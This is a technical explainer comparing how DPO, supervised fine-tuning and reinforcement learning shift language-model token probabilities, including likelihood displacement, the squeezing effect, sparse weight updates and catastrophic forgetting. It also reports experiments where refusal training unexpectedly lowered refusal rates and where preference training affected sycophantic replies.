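When "Sure 12" is preferred over "Sure 13", DPO changes only the answer logits, as the trainer intends. When "Well 12" is preferred over "Sure 13", the opener logits move by 0.05, more than the answer logits move after either opener (0.02 and 0.03). The average change to the opener logits over all pairs is zero, as it was for the policy gradient, because "Well" is equally common among chosen and rejected responses. The standard deviation for a single pair is about 0.03, so a small batch can still change the opener logits noticeably.

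The zero depends on who wrote the two sides. Suppose the chosen responses begin with an unrewarded token v with frequency q⁺(v), and the rejected responses with frequency q⁻(v). At the start, the average push on v is

0.05 · ( q⁺(v) − q⁻(v) )

whereas SFT on the chosen responses would push it by q⁺(v) − π(v). Unlike SFT, DPO picks up only the habits that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. If one author wrote both sides and always opens with "Well", SFT pushes "Well" by 0.7 and DPO does not push it at all. If that author wrote only the chosen side and the model wrote the rejected side, DPO's push is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035.

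DPO's formula also lacks the term π(v), so its push on a token does not shrink as the token becomes more likely. Only the falling weight reduces the push, so a chance imbalance in the preferences can change a token's probability a lot. Suppose ten pairs have the same correct answer on both sides, one opening with "Well" and the other with "Sure", and the annotator happens to choose "Well" six times. The DPO loss on these pairs is lowest when σ(m) = 0.6 for "Well" over "Sure", which requires m ≈ 0.41. With β = 0.1, the log-odds of "Well" must then rise by about 4.1, which raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.96. The SFT loss on the ten chosen responses is lowest when that probability is 0.60. Training may stop well short of either minimum.

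### Why the chosen response can become less likely

DPO's objective only requires the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses to widen, which can happen when both fall, if the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". Other responses must then gain probability. Razin and colleagues call the displacement "benign" if those responses are as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and "catastrophic" if they are much worse.

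The first-order formula for how one response affects another shows when this can happen. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and write ‖g‖² for the inner product of a gradient with itself. After one DPO step with learning rate η and weight w,

Δ log π(y⁺) ≈ η · w · ( ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ )

Δ log π(y⁻) ≈ η · w · ( ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² )

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement and derives it for a family of losses that depend on the gap. The gap always grows, by η · w · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², but the chosen response becomes more probable only if the inner product of g⁺ and g⁻ is smaller than ‖g⁺‖².

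Suppose the chosen response in the earlier two-weight network has gradient (1, 1) and the rejected one has gradient (2, 1). Their inner product is 3, ‖g⁺‖² is 2 and ‖g⁻‖² is 5. The chosen log-probability changes in proportion to 2 − 3 = −1 and the rejected one in proportion to 3 − 5 = −2, so both fall and the gap grows by 1. If the preference were reversed, the chosen log-probability would rise by 2 and the rejected one by 1, so training would make the rejected response more likely. Yuan and colleagues observed both patterns on a dataset of summaries. They report that the rejected gradient is often larger, in which case a large enough inner product makes both responses less likely.

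Words that both responses share after their first difference are one source of a large inner product. Suppose both responses end with the same word, to which the model gives probability 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.8 in the rejected one. Training pushes the word up in proportion to 0.1 in the first context and down in proportion to 0.2 in the second. If the model treats the two contexts as nearly the same, the downward push is larger, and the word becomes less likely even in the chosen response. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs that differ in a single token, assuming that the later tokens are more predictable in the chosen response. In that response, the differing token becomes more likely, every token after it becomes less likely, and the probability of the text before it stays the same. A longer shared ending lowers the chosen response's probability more.

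One experiment used preference optimisation to train GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. When both responses continued with the word "sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and it fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". Across the two responses, the gradients for the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those for the identical words were closely aligned, with cosine similarities near 1 for some of them. The identical words, which carried no preference, therefore made the chosen response less likely.

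### Similar responses and the model's features

Displacement also occurs when there are no later words. In each run, Razin and colleagues trained a model on a single prompt with one-token responses, after a round of SFT on the preferred tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. With the same pair, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44 in Gemma-2B. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" gained probability. These figures are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

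This differs from the table above, where the chosen answer's logit always rises, because the table treats each logit as a number that training can set freely. In a real model, a logit is the inner product of the features of the text so far and a vector for the token. DPO moves the features in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which changes the logit of every token.

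Suppose each token's vector is a single number for how strongly the token expresses agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the chosen number minus the rejected one is −1 − (−2) = 1, so training raises the feature, say by 0.5. The logit of "No" then falls by 0.5, that of "Never" falls by 1, and that of "Yes" rises by 0.5. "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the trainer wanted, but "Yes" has risen relative to both. Training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which helps the chosen token, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

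Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability falls more when its vector aligns more closely with the rejected token's vector, and when the vectors of other likely tokens align more closely with the difference between the two. Their theorem makes the simplifying assumption that the features are free parameters. Yuan and colleagues prove that, for single tokens, the chosen token's probability always rises, but they hold the features fixed and train only the last layer. The two proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions. Razin and colleagues' assumption is closer to practice, since full fine-tuning changes the features.

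For longer responses, the theorem adds a dependence on the features at every position, and Razin and colleagues turn this into a similarity score. If H⁺ is the sum of the feature vectors over all positions of the chosen response and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score predicts more displacement. This was checked by training three models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range. On the preference dataset UltraFeedback, the ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement exactly. The chosen responses became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring pairs and much less likely after training on the highest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

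That last result partly conflicts with the GPT-2 experiment, where shared words caused the fall. This may be because the sentiment pairs were nearly identical by design, whereas two responses from an ordinary preference dataset may share few words and still have similar features. The score also depends on length, because the features rarely point in opposing directions. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the relevant inner products on UltraFeedback were positive. A rejected response longer than the chosen one therefore tends to raise the score, so the length of the rejected text can affect the chosen text even if nobody was judging length.

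### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland explain where the lost probability goes using only the negative half of the gradient. Lowering the log-probability of a rejected token y pushes its logit down by 1 − π(y) and pushes the logit of every other token v up by π(v), where π is the model's probability for each token. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest upward push. If the rejected token was already unlikely, it has almost no probability to lose, so the leading token's gain comes mainly from tokens ranked between the two.

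For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one in a single large step with a learning rate of 1. The probabilities become 0.89, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.002. The rejected token loses less than one percentage point, but the first token gains nine, and the second and third lose nearly half of their probability, although neither was rejected. If training pushed down the first token instead, its probability would fall to 0.74 and the other three would all gain.

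Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It should be stronger for off-policy pairs, because the model being trained probably assigns a low probability to the rejected text. So where the text came from matters for DPO even when the chosen and rejected responses have all the same habits and the average push on those habits is zero.

To test the idea, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many related responses. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all became less likely. Paraphrases of chosen responses fell faster than the chosen responses themselves, presumably because training also pushed their probabilities down but did not directly raise them. To find where the probability went, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position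 in the chosen responses. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses by less, from about −130 to −90.

So the text that gained most probability was text that nobody had chosen. Squeezing makes a model's most likely wording more likely, even if that wording was poor to begin with, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how each half of the DPO gradient affects the likelihood of the responses the model writes at the end of training. In Pythia-2.8B, the upward push on chosen responses mattered most at first, but the downward push on rejected ones gradually came to dominate. They did not test for squeezing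 directly, but one would expect the downward push to gain influence if squeezing were occurring.

### When refusal training reduces refusals

The most serious case of displacement recorded here comes from a 2024 experiment in which Razin and colleagues used DPO to make models refuse more often. For every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, they sampled two responses each from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a separate reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind.

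After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The trainers had not asked for helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The responses in such a pair share the behaviour that the trainer cares about and differ only in wording. DPO then lowers the probability of one refusal to favour the other, much as it lowered the probability of "Never" to favour "No". Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals had higher similarity scores than mixed pairs, and training on either kind alone also reduced refusals.

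These were the models' own responses, so on-policy sampling evidently does not prevent displacement. Neither does the zero average from the table, since Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random. Swapping the two sides of a pair reverses its gradient, so at the first step randomly labelled pairs have no average effect on the probability of any response. The mixed pairs favour refusal, so on average the first step should have made refusals more likely. The fall in their probability must have come from the particular labels drawn or from later steps. Later steps seem the more likely cause, since a log-probability can fall without limit but cannot rise above zero.

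Razin and colleagues also tried several remedies. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, refusals became more common than before training. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with larger shares refusals fell again. Adding an SFT term for the chosen responses prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models caused no displacement, so on-policy pairs are not always safer.

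Yuan and colleagues' comparison of ten losses on the summary data, using Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, supports parts of this account. With plain DPO, both responses tended to become less likely, but the chosen one consistently became more likely with the four losses that include an explicit term for it. This matches the mathematics, because such a term strengthens g⁺ without strengthening g⁻. The gap-based loss SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length, which relaxes the condition for the ideal outcome when lengths are very unequal but doesn't guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely.

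Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more probable, so the later negative push causes less squeezing. With ChatGPT as the judge, the modified model won 47% of comparisons against the usual one before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude 3 as the judge, it won 47% and 60%. None of these follow-ups repeats the refusal experiment, which used two small models and a dataset made up mostly of ties.

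### SFT and DPO on the same pairs

DPO looks better in direct comparisons with SFT. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to express the opinions of 13 demographic groups in the United States, such as Democrats or people on low incomes. For each survey question, the chosen reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for another one. DPO used both replies, while SFT used only the chosen one. This gives 52 matched combinations of model and group.

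DPO produced a larger intended gain than SFT in 83% of cases. Averaged over groups, the share of held-out questions on which Llama-3.1-8B favoured the group's most common answer rose from 38.0% to 44.9% with SFT and to 48.0% with DPO. However, this measure compares the likelihoods the model gives to replies for each answer, and DPO trains on the same kind of comparison. The score would not change if all the replies became less likely together, so it cannot reveal displacement.

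The side effects appeared in the models' replies to posts where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. An automatic judge rated each reply's indirectness, meaning how far it hedged instead of giving a plain assessment, on a five-point scale. SFT lowered indirectness in all 52 combinations, while DPO lowered it in 48% of them and stayed close to the starting model. Averaged over the four models, the scores were about 1.9 after SFT and 3.3 after DPO. SFT also made replies less validating in 81% of combinations, compared with 46% for DPO.

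Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reference model in DPO's loss keeps the trained model near its starting point. The earlier formula provides another explanation, which they did not test. A larger model had written all the replies, both chosen and rejected, under an instruction to argue for one view without hedging. Both kinds were therefore direct, so q⁺ and q⁻ were about equal and DPO did little to make the model more direct. SFT does not compare replies, so it trained the model to imitate the replies' style, which was more direct than its own. If this explanation is right, DPO would also have changed the style had the rejected replies hedged.

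Less hedging isn't necessarily bad, but the study also measured changes that clearly are, such as the accuracy a model loses when the user hints at a wrong answer. On average, this loss was smaller after DPO than after SFT in three of the four models. In Llama it was larger (4.5 percentage points after DPO, 3.6 after SFT). The learning rate for DPO was half that for SFT, which could explain some of the smaller shifts but not the larger intended gain. Each model was trained only once per group and method, so agreement across models is the only way to separate the effect of the objective from chance variation between runs.

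These results do not contradict the refusal experiment, because replies that argue for opposing answers differ in the respect the trainer cares about, while two refusals do not. The squeezing effect is harder to reconcile with these results. Because another model had written the rejected replies, one might have expected strong squeezing and a visible change in style. Squeezing may not have had time to build up, since training lasted one epoch, compared with eight in Ren and Sutherland's measurements. Zhao and colleagues do not report the probabilities of the chosen replies, so some displacement may have occurred without affecting the measured behaviour.

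Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, find a similar advantage for DPO on the intended change and a possible disadvantage elsewhere. They trained Qwen3-4B to give less weight to power, one of ten basic human values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and tested six checkpoints each for DPO and SFT. The best gain was 0.125 for DPO and 0.029 for SFT, and four of the six SFT checkpoints moved the wrong way. The paper's results table shows the higher gain for DPO, although its text attributes the higher gain to SFT.

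Chen and Shen measured side effects by computing how strongly the shifts in the ten values correlate across test scenarios. This coupling ranged from 0.122 to 0.158 for DPO and from 0.099 to 0.128 for SFT. Coupling does not measure how far the other values moved, so DPO could have a higher coupling and still cause smaller shifts, as in the study of group opinions. The two averages differ by about 0.02, which is no larger than the standard deviations Chen and Shen report for the same measure in their prompting experiments. The comparison covers one model and one target value, and no SFT checkpoint came near DPO's gain, so it can't establish which method disturbs other values more for the same intended change.

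## How many token predictions change after each kind of training?

The gradients describe single training steps, so to see the accumulated effect, we compare a finished model with the model it started from. If the gradient analysis is right, reinforcement learning should mostly change predictions where the choice of token affects the reward, apart from random drift. SFT on someone else's text should change predictions wherever that author's writing habits differ from the model's.

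### Comparing two models position by position

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, make this comparison one token at a time. The trained model first writes a response. Both models then read it, and at each position each gives its probabilities for the next token. If p and q are the two distributions and m = (p + q)/2 is their average, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is

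JS(p, q) = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m)

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same whichever model comes first, unlike KL divergence. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, or about 0.69, for distributions with no token in common. In the earlier example, training changed the probabilities of "Sure" and "The" from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, a divergence of about 0.10. Meng and colleagues use 0.1 as the threshold for a high divergence.

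They compute the divergence only over tokens the model could sample. In their main setting, the model samples from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.7. This cutoff hides some changes and exaggerates others. Suppose training raises "Sure" from 0.75 to 0.95. Both truncated distributions contain only "Sure", so the divergence is 0, compared with 0.04 for the full distributions. If "Sure" instead falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and one other token gets the remaining 0.75, the truncated distributions share no tokens, and the divergence is 0.69 instead of 0.13.

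Truncation can therefore make changes look sparser than they are. Meng and colleagues found the same general pattern when they estimated the full distributions, so truncation alone does not explain the pattern. However, the exact percentages below probably depend on truncation.

### Where reinforcement learning changes predictions

The main experiment compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and no KL term, and the other with SimpleRL, a more conservative GRPO recipe. The test text was 32 responses to each problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

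The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. DAPO also improved the model more, raising the share of problems solved from about 8% to about 45%, compared with about 26% for SimpleRL. The changes are sparse only relative to the length of the response, since 17% of a 1,000-token response is still 170 tokens.

These two versions differ in several ways, so Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, changing only the upper clipping limit. With the tighter limit (0.2 instead of 0.28), fewer positions changed, but the largest changes were larger.

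On average, the divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. Meng and colleagues link the early changes to choosing an approach, and the late ones to formatting the answer and deciding when to stop. Individual responses varied a lot, with large changes scattered throughout. Numerals and operators mostly kept their probabilities, while function words and words that organise the reasoning changed more often. Whether a prediction changed did not depend on the word alone. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet its prediction barely changed in most places it occurred.

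Much of this is consistent with the policy gradient, which on average pushes a token in proportion to its probability. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, the alternatives get almost no push, and the starting model did have low entropy at most of the unchanged positions. The same proportionality explains why reinforcement learning rarely promotes an unlikely token. At high-divergence positions, the trained model's top choice was among the starting model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of these top choices had started with a probability below 0.01 under DAPO, and almost none had under SimpleRL.

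However, DAPO also changed some predictions of which the starting model had been confident, presumably because small pushes add up over many updates.

### Why the comparison with SFT is not a clean one

Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for five epochs on 42,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from another company. Far more positions had a high divergence than under DAPO. The changes were again largest near the start of the response but continued throughout. SFT also promoted tokens from outside the starting model's top three more often than DAPO did, as expected from its strong push on rare tokens.

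In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SFT changed token probabilities across whole responses, while reinforcement learning changed them for a small subset of tokens and left numbers and mathematical statements largely unchanged.

Both studies used DeepSeek-R1's text for SFT and the model's own text for reinforcement learning, so neither separates the effect of the objective from the effect of the text's source. Adding SFT on the model's own correct answers to the comparison could separate them.

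Fu and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high for SFT as for reinforcement learning. In the Qwen2.5-32B comparison, the test text differed too, because each trained model wrote its own responses. An SFT model that has learned DeepSeek-R1's style will produce phrases that the starting model considers unlikely, which may increase the number of positions where the two models' predictions differ. SFT on another model's reasoning changed many predictions in these comparisons, but SFT may not always do so.

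### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether changed predictions affect the answer, Meng and colleagues had the starting model and the trained model write one response together, a procedure they call cross-sampling. In the forward version, the starting model writes the response, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the JS divergence exceeds a threshold. The reverse version swaps the two models' roles. The thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.03 to 0.10.

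They also limited the number of interventions per response, and the main model finished alone once it reached that limit. The table gives the average number of interventions per response that brought accuracy roughly to the other model's level, excluding cases where both models chose the same token.

| Problems | Main model | Tokens supplied by | Tokens swapped | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
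|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Starting model | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Starting model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Starting model | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Starting model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Starting model | SimpleRL | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Starting model | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
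| AIME 2025 | Starting model | DAPO | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Starting model | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, and even the first few had a measurable effect. On AIME 2024, 29 swaps lowered the SimpleRL model's accuracy by about 17 percentage points, an average of 0.6 points per swap. The gains therefore come from many token choices that each make success slightly more likely, rather than from one decisive token.

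The mixed model follows the trained one wherever they differ noticeably, but the remaining small differences could still have added up. It is therefore informative that they turned out not to matter much for accuracy. Meng and colleagues prove that if the threshold applies to KL divergence, the KL divergence between the mixed and the trained model's whole responses is at most the threshold times the average number of positions without an intervention. With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 such positions, that limit is 27, which is far too loose to guarantee similar responses.

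The replacement tokens were mostly plausible, and many looked interchangeable with the originals. They affected success through the text that followed, so reinforcement learning can favor one of two wordings that a reader would consider equivalent.

### Giving some tokens more of the training signal

If a small set of tokens accounts for the gains, it might help to concentrate training on them. Meng and colleagues tested this by multiplying each token's advantage by

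w = 1 + 0.3 · (σ(α · K) − ½)

where σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss and K estimates how far the token's prediction has moved since the previous policy. With a positive α, tokens whose predictions are moving get up to 15% more weight. With a negative α, they get up to 15% less. Training began with α = 0 and gradually moved it towards 50 or −50.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three runs per setting, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 42.5% for ordinary DAPO, 45.1% with extra weight on tokens whose predictions change, and 44.9% with less weight on them. Because opposite weightings produced almost the same gain, the experiment gives little reason to think that the gain came from favouring these tokens, although Meng and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the targeted tokens drive the improvement. The spread between the ordinary runs was also about 1.4 points, more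 than half of the gain.

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning but blocked the gradient at tokens where the model had low entropy. Accuracy remained comparable to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning acts mainly on uncertain tokens and leaves confident predictions largely unchanged.

Blocking those gradients removes little from the update, because a token's gradient is already small when the model is nearly certain of it. In this experiment, the small gradients were not needed for accuracy on mathematics problems, but they could still do harm elsewhere. Some reinforcement learning recipes also change confident predictions, as DAPO did in the larger model. A later section covers methods that use token weights to limit side effects.

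### Do few changed predictions mean few side effects?

A model with fewer changed predictions doesn't necessarily have fewer side effects. One reason, which comes from cross-sampling, is that a response can take a different course after a single token. Suppose 20 of 1,000 positions have changed, and at each of them the two models would choose different tokens 30% of the time. The chance that they agree at all 20 is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so almost every response will differ somewhere, even though 98% of the predictions given the same text are identical. Changes to when the model stops can also make its responses much longer while affecting only a few positions.

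The number of changed positions also doesn't measure the size of the changes. The KL divergence between two models' whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each position. Twenty positions with a divergence of 0.5 each contribute 10 to this sum, as do 1,000 positions with a divergence of 0.01 each. This matters because *RL's Razor* attributes forgetting to KL divergence on the new task.

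Meng and colleagues also compared the models on a narrow range of text: competition mathematics, the training problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Those tests provide little evidence of how the models would answer, for instance, a request for personal advice. Changes to shared weights can alter predictions there even when the mathematical responses look nearly the same.

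A large number of changes is not necessarily bad, either. SFT may change hundreds of word choices without harming any ability, and reinforcement learning may turn a refusal into compliance by changing one early token. Cross-sampling identifies the tokens that matter for getting the answer right. To find side effects, researchers would have to score the mixed responses on something the reward does not measure.

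### The dispute over sparse weight updates

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in weights rather than token predictions. It compared published models before and after fine-tuning, counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes DPO, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT.

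The changed weights were spread across nearly all parts of the network. Between runs with different random seeds, the changed weights overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but allowed only those weights to change, the new model performed at least as well on their tests. They suggest that such sparse updates may explain why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities.

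But few changed weights do not imply few changed predictions. A single weight near the output can affect every prediction, and changes to many weights can cancel out. Mukherjee and colleagues' own comparisons also suggest that the objective is not the main cause:

| Training | Source of the text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct responses | The model itself | 91.2% |
| SFT on correct responses, resampled repeatedly | The model itself | 69.4% |
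| SFT | Other sources | 6.8% |
| DPO | Close to the model's own distribution | 81.4% |
| DPO | Far from the model's own distribution | 6.8% and 7.7% |

SFT on the model's own correct answers left most weights unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar text changed nearly all of them. The studies of token predictions lack this comparison, but it measures changes in weights rather than in predictions. It also isn't fully controlled, because several of the models are public releases that may differ in learning rate and length of training. Removing the KL term from a GRPO run made little difference: 68.8% of weights were unchanged without it, compared with 69.8% with it.

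*RL's Razor* attributes the sparsity to rounding. Many training runs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. A small enough change to a weight disappears when the computer rounds the weight to the nearest value the format can store. When *RL's Razor* repeated the training in float32, a 32-bit format, the sparsity vanished and performance was identical.

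*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the rounding limit at roughly 1/256 of a weight's size, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Common optimisers move a weight by about the learning rate at each step, so with a learning rate of 0.000001, a visible change would take around 80 steps in the same direction. With the rate Fu and colleagues used for SFT, it would take about 16. Many training programs accumulate small changes in a float32 copy of the weights, but the model computes its predictions from the bfloat16 copy, so these changes have no effect until their total crosses a rounding boundary.

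Rounding might also explain part of the overlap between runs. Smaller weights need smaller changes to cross the rounding limit, so they are likely to show up as changed in every run.

Later work has not fully settled the dispute. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) accepts that bfloat16 makes updates look sparser, but argues that reinforcement learning also has a real tendency to avoid certain weights. It reports that the visible updates overlap less than expected by chance with the "principal" weights, which contribute most to the main directions of the original network's weight matrices. The effect is stronger when the comparison leaves out small weights. This test does not clearly rule out rounding as the cause, because rounding also hides more changes in large weights than in small ones. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) again finds fewer changed weights after reinforcement learning than after SFT, but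 it also counts them in bfloat16.

The total size of the changes is less sensitive to rounding than the number of changed weights. Meng and colleagues compared reinforcement learning and SFT using the same dataset size and number of steps. They divided the summed absolute change by the sum of the absolute weights before and after training. The ratio was 0.0014 after reinforcement learning and 0.0035 after SFT for Qwen2.5-32B, and 0.0014 and 0.0094 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Since the denominator counts the weights twice, the average change after reinforcement learning was about 0.3% of the average weight, just below the rounding limit of about 0.4%. After SFT it was 0.7% in the larger model and 1.9% in the smaller one, both above the limit. Counting changed weights in bfloat16 could therefore make a moderate difference in the size of the changes look like a qualitative difference between the methods.

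## Why does reinforcement learning disturb other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning?

A model may lose other abilities even if its weights and predictions change only slightly. Researchers test for this directly by training a model on one task and checking its scores on others. They call a severe drop in those scores catastrophic forgetting. Most comparisons from 2025 and 2026 find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but researchers disagree about why.

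### Forgetting at equal skill on the new task

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. The SFT runs on mathematics and chemistry used correct responses from stronger models (DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o). The paper measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding.

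A higher learning rate can increase both learning and forgetting, so one run of each method is not enough for a useful comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and kept those close to the best trade-off between learning and forgetting for each method. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while the other scores hardly changed. SFT lowered those scores much more for the same improvement. In mathematics, they fell sharply even when SFT produced only small gains. In chemistry and tool use, most of the decline occurred as SFT approached high accuracy on the new task.

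A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed a similar difference when it was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. Language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off after SFT on chemistry, although the larger models started from higher scores.

### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier to find out what determines forgetting, because they needed hundreds of complete training runs, which would be too expensive with a language model. They first trained the classifier to label pictures of clothing and to recognise whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, so an image of a 4 can be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the classifier further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at labelling clothing.

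The reward doesn't depend on which correct label the model chooses, just as it doesn't depend on the choice between "Sure" and "Well", but SFT trains the model to copy the labels the trainer supplies. One version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used two labels for even digits and two for odd digits.

Forgetting followed a single curve for all the methods when plotted against KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence of the trained model π from the starting model π₀ on the new task. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve accounts for.

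| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between predictions | 0.80 |
| Size of weight changes (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of activation changes (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

In the language models, KL(π₀ ‖ π) had an R² of 0.71.

The two-token example from earlier shows how an unrewarded token can increase the divergence. The starting model answers "12" with probability 0.6 and writes "Well 12" with probability 0.18. Suppose a trained model always answers "12" but still uses both openers as before. Then KL(π ‖ π₀) is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. If it always writes "Well 12", the divergence is log(1/0.18), or 1.71. Both models earn the full reward, and the extra 1.20 comes entirely from the opener. (The opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), would be infinite for both because they have ruled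 out "13".)

If staying close to the starting model limits forgetting, SFT should also cause little forgetting when its labels keep the model close. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in a toy task with an "oracle" that drew correct labels in the proportions the starting network already used. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning roughly matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The SFT loss is therefore not harmful in itself, at least in this task. Building such an oracle for text would be much harder, because a question can have a vast number of correct responses.

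### Separating the source of the text from negative examples

GRPO differs from ordinary SFT in two obvious ways: it trains on the model's own text, and it pushes down wrong responses. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of the text | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
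| Other authors | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones, all with the same weight. It is therefore SFT on text the model has just generated. SimPO, the preference method without a reference model, used chosen responses from the SFT data and rejected responses from another model.

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. At the same accuracy, the two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, had smaller KL divergences and forgot less. This suggests that the difference comes from training on the model's own text rather than from using negative examples. It also agrees with the gradient analysis, in which both on-policy methods have an average push of zero on unrewarded tokens.

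The SimPO result is harder to derive from the gradients. A preference loss mostly ignores habits that the chosen and rejected responses share, so SimPO might be expected to cause less change than SFT. But here the chosen and rejected responses could have different authors and different habits, and text to which the model assigns low probability can also cause the squeezing effect. The four-way test covers only one task and one language model, so its result may depend on the particular pairs used.

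### Does policy gradient find the closest solution?

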